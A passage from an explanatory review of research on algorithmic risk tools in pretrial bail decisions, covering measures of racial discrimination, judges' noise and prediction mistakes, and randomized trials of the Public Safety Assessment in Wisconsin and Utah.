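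Let $T=1$ if the algorithm recommends release, and let $Y^*=1$ if the defendant would commit misconduct when free. Misconduct here means either a missed court date or a new arrest, which is broader than the bail study's main outcome. Arnold and colleagues define algorithmic discrimination as

$$\Delta=(1-\bar\mu)\,(\delta^0_w-\delta^0_b)+\bar\mu\,(\delta^1_w-\delta^1_b)$$

where $\delta^0$ is the release rate among defendants who would behave well, $\delta^1$ is the rate among those who would not, the subscripts mark white and Black defendants, and $\bar\mu$ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct. A positive $\Delta$ means discrimination against Black defendants. Intent plays no part in the definition.

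Nobody observes $Y^*$ for a jailed defendant. Arnold and colleagues got around this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as contraction does. They plotted misconduct among released defendants against the release rate of each of 268 judges, separately by race, and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. Unlike contraction, this method goes beyond the release rates of real judges, and some of the most lenient release around 85%, so the estimate relies on the trend continuing. The longer working paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), reports estimates of $\Delta$ between 7.9 and 8.6 points using straight, curved and locally fitted trend lines, so the choice among those three matters little.

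When set to release 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Most of that gap, 7.9 points or 76.0%, remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A simpler regression-based score, modeled on a widely used risk assessment tool, had a gap of 6.7 points by the same measure, so the algorithm's use of decision trees does not explain the gap.

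The published estimates imply that, among defendants who would commit misconduct if released, the algorithm releases about 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Among those who would not, the implied rates are roughly 85% and 83%, a difference that Arnold and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The algorithm's unequal treatment is therefore mostly among defendants who would commit misconduct, and a test limited to those who would not could miss it.

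Judges also discriminate by this definition. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found that judges in the same cases released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, and that a gap of 4.2 points remained between defendants with equal misconduct potential. At least 87% of judges contributed to this remaining gap. Both racial bias and statistical discrimination (acting on real differences in average risk between groups) were among its causes.

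The racial gap in treatment among equally risky defendants is 7.9 points for the algorithm and 4.2 for judges, which suggests that an unconstrained rule would treat these defendants less equally than judges do. This fits the small rise in Black detention that Kleinberg and colleagues found at the judges' jailing rate. It does not undermine their constrained results. If anything, equal detention rates would slightly overcorrect by Arnold and colleagues' standard, because about 2.5 points of the algorithm's 10.4-point gap reflect differences in misconduct rather than unequal treatment.

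Those differences need not be innate or fair. Misconduct includes new arrests, and heavier policing of Black neighborhoods can raise the rearrest rate of released Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues hold such conditions fixed to isolate what the release decision adds, so a score of zero on their measure would still leave any bias from earlier stages in place.

### Correcting the algorithm

The same three economists went on to build an algorithm that passes their own test, in Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. They worked with linear scores, which add up weighted inputs, because most courts that use risk scores use that kind. In a linear score the discrimination can be traced to its parts:

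$$\Delta=\sum_k \Gamma_k\,\beta_k$$

In this version, $\Delta$ is a gap in risk scores rather than release rates. $\beta_k$ is the weight on input $k$, and $\Gamma_k$ is the difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Black defendants in New York were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The score puts positive weight on such convictions, so this input raises Black defendants' scores. Nearly all 12 inputs shifted scores in the same direction, and together they made the average score 2.5 points, or 8%, higher for Black defendants than white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

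The correction subtracts $\Gamma_k$ from each input for Black defendants before the weights are fitted, which removes the gap by construction. The corrected score was also more accurate than the conventional one, with a mean squared error 12.1% lower. Arnold and colleagues describe this as a rare "free lunch."

They removed the discrimination without a net loss of accuracy only because they made two changes at once. Adjusting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants cut the error by about 12.5% and barely changed the discrimination. Removing the discrimination then reversed a small part of that improvement, much as equal detention rates in the bail study reduced the gain from 24.7% to 23.0%.

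Both remedies are legally difficult because they require the algorithm to know each defendant's race. American law has two main tests for discrimination, disparate impact, which concerns effects, and disparate treatment, which concerns purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied the first, striking down a diploma requirement for promotion that shut out Black workers and had little to do with the job, whatever the company's motive. A race-blind score that rates Black defendants as riskier than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct may fail that test. A score with race-adjusted inputs, or a separate release threshold for each race, may fail the second. Arnold and colleagues call the legal standing of their corrected algorithms unclear, and the quotas in the New York simulations face much the same problem. A court might therefore forbid the corrections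 that make the rule fairer with the least loss of performance.

### Work and family

A job or a marriage is a natural reason for a judge to show mercy, but the New York files recorded neither. Detaining a parent, for instance, also affects the children. To look for such a $v$, Kleinberg and colleagues used a dataset that recorded the employment and marital status of 3,488 defendants from 1976–78.

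The worry about omitted payoffs had some basis for employment and marriage. When it ranked defendants by risk alone, the rule jailed more employed people and more married people than judges had. A cap on the number of employed or married defendants the rule may detain, similar to the constraint used for race, prevents this.

The judges' reasons are less clear. They may have valued work and family for their own sake, in which case the unconstrained rule's advantage is overstated. Or they may have treated a job and a spouse as signs that a defendant would return to court, as New York's statute encouraged, but given those signs too much weight. In that case the extra releases were prediction errors, and the rule correctly undid them. The sample is too small and too old to distinguish between the two explanations.

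## Why judges misjudge risk, and what happens when courts use such tools

Giving too much weight to a defendant's job or marriage would be one kind of prediction error. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for other kinds in the main New York data. They had already used contraction to show that judges rank defendants differently from the algorithm.

### Charges and noise

One error judges make is giving the current charge more weight than its predictive value justifies. They tend to release high-risk defendants arrested on minor charges and to jail low-risk defendants arrested on serious ones. This may be because the charge is the reason for the hearing, while missed court dates in old cases are easier to overlook.

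Another error is inconsistency. To study it, Kleinberg and colleagues built a "predicted judge", a model trained on judges' decisions instead of defendants' behavior. It estimates from the case file how likely judges are to release someone. One can write a judge's impression of a defendant's risk as

$$r=m(x)+z+\varepsilon$$

where $m(x)$ is how judges usually read a file with the recorded facts $x$, $z$ is real information that only the judge has, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as the judge's mood or the memory of the previous case. The predicted judge keeps $m(x)$, including bad habits such as overweighting the charge, and drops the other two terms. If the private information is worth more than the noise costs, real judges should do better than this model of them.

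Judges do worse than a model that predicts their own usual decisions. Kleinberg and his colleagues conclude that the noise in judges' decisions outweighs the benefit of their private information, so judges would decide better if they stuck to their usual practice. However, part of the model's advantage may come from learning from many judges, since the average of many opinions is often better than a single one.

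Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) present evidence of noise in other courts in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*. In one study they cite, Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after upset losses by the state university's football team.

Kleinberg and colleagues attribute 25.9% of the performance gap between judges and the algorithm to inconsistency and 10.5% to misordering, meaning that judges rank defendants in the wrong order of risk. The other 63.6% is unexplained, so the evidence that judges predict badly is much stronger than the explanation of why they do.

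### A test that gives judges the benefit of the doubt

Judges may still have goals or information missing from the data. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a statistical test of whether any preferences of a specified kind, combined with any private information, could justify a judge's choices.

The test builds on the judge's risk threshold, $b/a$. Suppose that a judge's threshold may depend on a defendant's race and age, but is the same for everyone of the same race and age group. If the judge predicts accurately, everyone released in that group has a risk no higher than the threshold, and everyone jailed has a risk no lower. Averages must follow the same pattern. However one slices the group by other recorded facts,

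$$\text{failure rate of the released in any slice}\;\le\;\frac{b}{a}\;\le\;\text{failure rate of the jailed in any slice}$$

Nobody can observe how many jailed defendants would have missed court, but lenient judges' cases can be used to estimate an upper limit. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each hear 100 similar low-risk defendants. The lenient judge jails five and releases 95, of whom five miss court. Even if all five jailed defendants would also have missed court, that makes at most ten of the 100. The strict judge jails 20 and releases 80, of whom four miss court. Since the two groups are similar, at most ten of the strict judge's defendants would miss court if all were released, which leaves at most six among the 20 jailed, or 30%.

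Now suppose that in a high-risk part of the same group, 40% of the people the strict judge releases miss court. The judge has accepted a 40% risk from some defendants and refused a risk of at most 30% from others. No single risk threshold is consistent with both decisions, whatever the judge saw in the courtroom.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report results for the 25 judges with the most cases, 243,118 in all. They divided each group of defendants into ten levels of risk, predicted by a model trained on other judges' cases. 20% of the judges failed the test when the threshold could vary with race and age, and 32% failed when it could vary with race and whether the charge was a felony. These figures are corrected for the false alarms that come with running many tests. Without the correction, they would be 48% and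 56%.

A judge may be tough on felonies for reasons other than flight risk, which reflects a preference rather than a mistaken prediction. The felony version of the test helps separate the two because it lets judges be as tough on felonies as they like. Eight of the 25 judges still failed it.

The judges who failed the test underreacted to risk. Their decisions imply that they saw less difference between the safest and riskiest defendants than there was. The largest violations all involved defendants in the bottom or top two tenths of predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the middle six tenths, every judge passed. This underreaction is consistent with judges giving too much weight to the charge, because a judge who looks mainly at the charge will miss much of the difference between a clean record and a long history of missed hearings.

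The "at least 20%" estimate is cautious in one respect, because a judge can make many bad predictions and still pass a test that allows for any private information. But the test also assumes that only the characteristics on the chosen list affect how much a judge minds detaining someone, which makes it more likely to find mistakes. It assumes that everything else, including prior record and whatever the judge learns in court, affects only the judge's estimate of risk. Without some limit like this, a judge could have a different preference for each defendant, and no set of decisions would count as a mistake.

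The assumption could fail if, for example, parents of young children are more likely to miss court and judges are reluctant to jail them. The test would then count deliberate leniency as prediction mistakes. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this, and describe their results as a joint test of the judges' predictions and the assumption about their preferences.

They also simulated a statistical rule making every decision in place of the judges who failed. They counted two harms, releasing someone who misses court and jailing someone who would have attended, and compared the worst plausible outcomes under the rule and under the judges. The rule did better at most of the weights they tried for an unnecessary detention, but at relative weights between 0.3 and 0.8 it did no better or did worse.

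This large exception probably arises because very low or very high costs make the decision easy, since a rule can jail or release nearly everyone. At costs in between, it matters more which people go to jail, and a judge's private information may help. A narrower rule looks safer. Rambachan found that replacing judges only where they make systematic mistakes "dominates the status quo". In New York, that would mean leaving defendants in the middle of the risk range to the judges.

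### How judges respond to a tool

Kleinberg and colleagues compare their study to a Phase 2 drug trial, which looks for signs that a treatment works before a large-scale test. They did not test how judges would respond to the algorithm's predictions. In almost every American court that uses such a tool, the judge is free to ignore it.

Some evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges already had risk predictions when a new policy in June 2011 added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The method for calculating risk stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared the change in bail decisions for these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50%.

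The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the change. After allowing for this, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

Albright's explanation is that when a defendant released on the tool's recommendation misses court, the tool's designers take some of the blame that would otherwise fall on the judge. In the threshold model, this lowers $a$, the harm a failure does to the judge, so the judge will accept more risk. A tool can therefore change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. The New York simulations leave out this effect.

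The effect of such tools on judges' decisions may not last. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite Stevenson's 2018 study of the same Kentucky policy as an example of decisions returning to their old pattern within a few years.

Judges who override a risk tool might be using private information or adding noise. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to determine which explanation was right in a large mid-Atlantic city that had long used such a tool. They compared each judge's misconduct rate (missed court dates or new arrests) with the rate the tool alone would have produced at the same release rate. They estimated what jailed defendants would have done if released, using a method similar to the one Arnold and colleagues used in New York.

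Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Roughly 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides with a coin flip. The 10% who did better than the tool had about as much experience as the rest, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and her coauthors repeated the predicted-judge comparison separately for the two groups. The skilled judges did better than a model of their own decisions, and the less skilled judges did worse. So private information outweighs noise for some judges, even if not for most. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, skilled judges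 put more importance on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while less skilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

The results support letting some judges override a tool and restraining others. They do not show whether the tool helped the city's judges, because every judge had it.

### Randomized trials

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, made that comparison with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA turns a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history into scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and new crime, plus a warning flag for violence. A local formula converts the scores into a recommendation on bail and supervision. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials called commissioners received the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings.

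In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), Griffin, Danser and colleagues found that commissioners moved modestly toward the tool's recommendations. For defendants who scored 5 for risk of new crime, commissioners allowed release without payment in 45% of cases with the tool and 58% without it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But the tool had no detectable effect on missed court dates, new crime, days in jail or racial fairness. New crime occurred in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it.

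Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not separate defendants well, since people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Bail itself also seemed to have little effect, as they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after release without payment but not under a stricter bail condition.

Neither explanation contradicts the New York simulations, which used a more flexible algorithm and assumed that the algorithm decided who went to jail. In Dane County, the time people spent in jail did not change, so the trial was unlikely to reproduce gains that come from jailing different people. It does show that giving courts predictions can have little effect on outcomes, especially when a court responds to high risk by setting a small bail amount that may not change anyone's behavior.

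Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from the trial, about 1,900 cases, to measure how often decisions matched what defendants would do if released without payment. Access to the tool made commissioners agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not reduce their error rate. The tool alone tended to do worse than the commissioners, mainly because it recommended bail for more people who would have behaved well.

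This comparison is less favorable to the tool than those that hold the release rate fixed. It counts a needless bail order and a missed hearing as equally bad errors. Most defendants come to court, so whoever sets bail more often will usually make more errors by this count, even if they rank risk better. In cases that commissioners decided without seeing the tool's recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail about 36% of the time, and commissioners set it about 25% of the time. Some of the tool's poor result may therefore come from the risk threshold the county chose for recommending bail.

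Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyze 9,855 cases from a newer trial of the same tool in four Utah counties. The judges were much stricter than the tool. When it recommended release without bail, judges who did not see the recommendation agreed with it about 20% of the time, and judges who saw it agreed about 28% of the time.

The judges worked only from electronic files, with no defendant or lawyer present, and the researchers obtained the same material, including the police officers' written accounts of the arrests. This removes much of the worry that the judges acted on information the researchers couldn't see, such as a defendant's demeanor or a lawyer's arguments in court.

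Imai and colleagues use the trial to argue that courts need a different kind of score. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not what the same defendant would do with bail. They divide defendants into four groups: those who would stay out of trouble either way, those who would offend either way, those who would offend only without bail, and those who would offend only with it. Bail prevents crime only in the third group. A "triage score" would account for all four possibilities and the drawbacks of each decision. The paper sets out the theory for such scores but does not build one for courts to use.

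### New York's new tool

New York replaced its 2003 checklist in November 2019. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, a research center linked to Ludwig and Mullainathan, helped develop the new release assessment with the Criminal Justice Agency and a firm called Luminosity. The team used machine learning to estimate how each fact about a defendant relates to failure to appear, then presented the result as a weighted sum that judges and lawyers could follow. The assessment therefore builds on the bail study but does not use the same algorithm.

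According to Ludwig and Mullainathan's account of their own project, the old checklist recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new tool recommends it for 83.9% of Black defendants and 83.5% of white defendants. The city set the new cutoffs using estimates of how far releases could rise without increasing missed court dates. Although the new recommendations were nearly equal, judges released white defendants at a rate about three percentage points higher.

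These figures show what the tool recommended and roughly how judges responded, but not whether missed court dates stayed level. That is hard to establish because a state bail reform took effect in January 2020, about two months after the tool's launch, and ended money bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies.

The reform also limits what the 2008–2013 data can show about New York now. Many of the low-risk people whom the simulated rule would have freed faced charges for which judges can no longer set bail, so the possible reduction in jailing is probably smaller, but the old cases don't show by how much. Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether their findings about judges' mistakes apply after the reform.

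Koepke and Robinson, two critics of risk assessment in bail reform, object more broadly that tools trained on cases from before a reform mispredict risk after it. For example, if a city starts sending text reminders of court dates, fewer people will miss court. A tool trained on older cases will still predict the old rate of missed court dates, and judges may jail people because of a risk that the reform has already reduced.

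Ludwig and Mullainathan do not address this objection directly, but they blame the poor record of such tools on "shoddy construction" rather than anything inherent in machine learning. Builders ignore the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, predict one outcome when judges care about several, and give little thought to when a judge should override the prediction. Courts often buy tools that they cannot evaluate, and no regulator requires the tools to be tested first, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

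That answer works well for a tool that was bad from the start, but less well for one that a reform has made obsolete, because even a careful builder cannot train a tool on behavior under a law that has not yet taken effect. The tool has to be checked against new cases and refitted. A reform can make this easier if it leads courts to release people whose behavior nobody could previously observe. But someone has to do the work, and that may not happen quickly. New York kept its previous checklist for 16 years.
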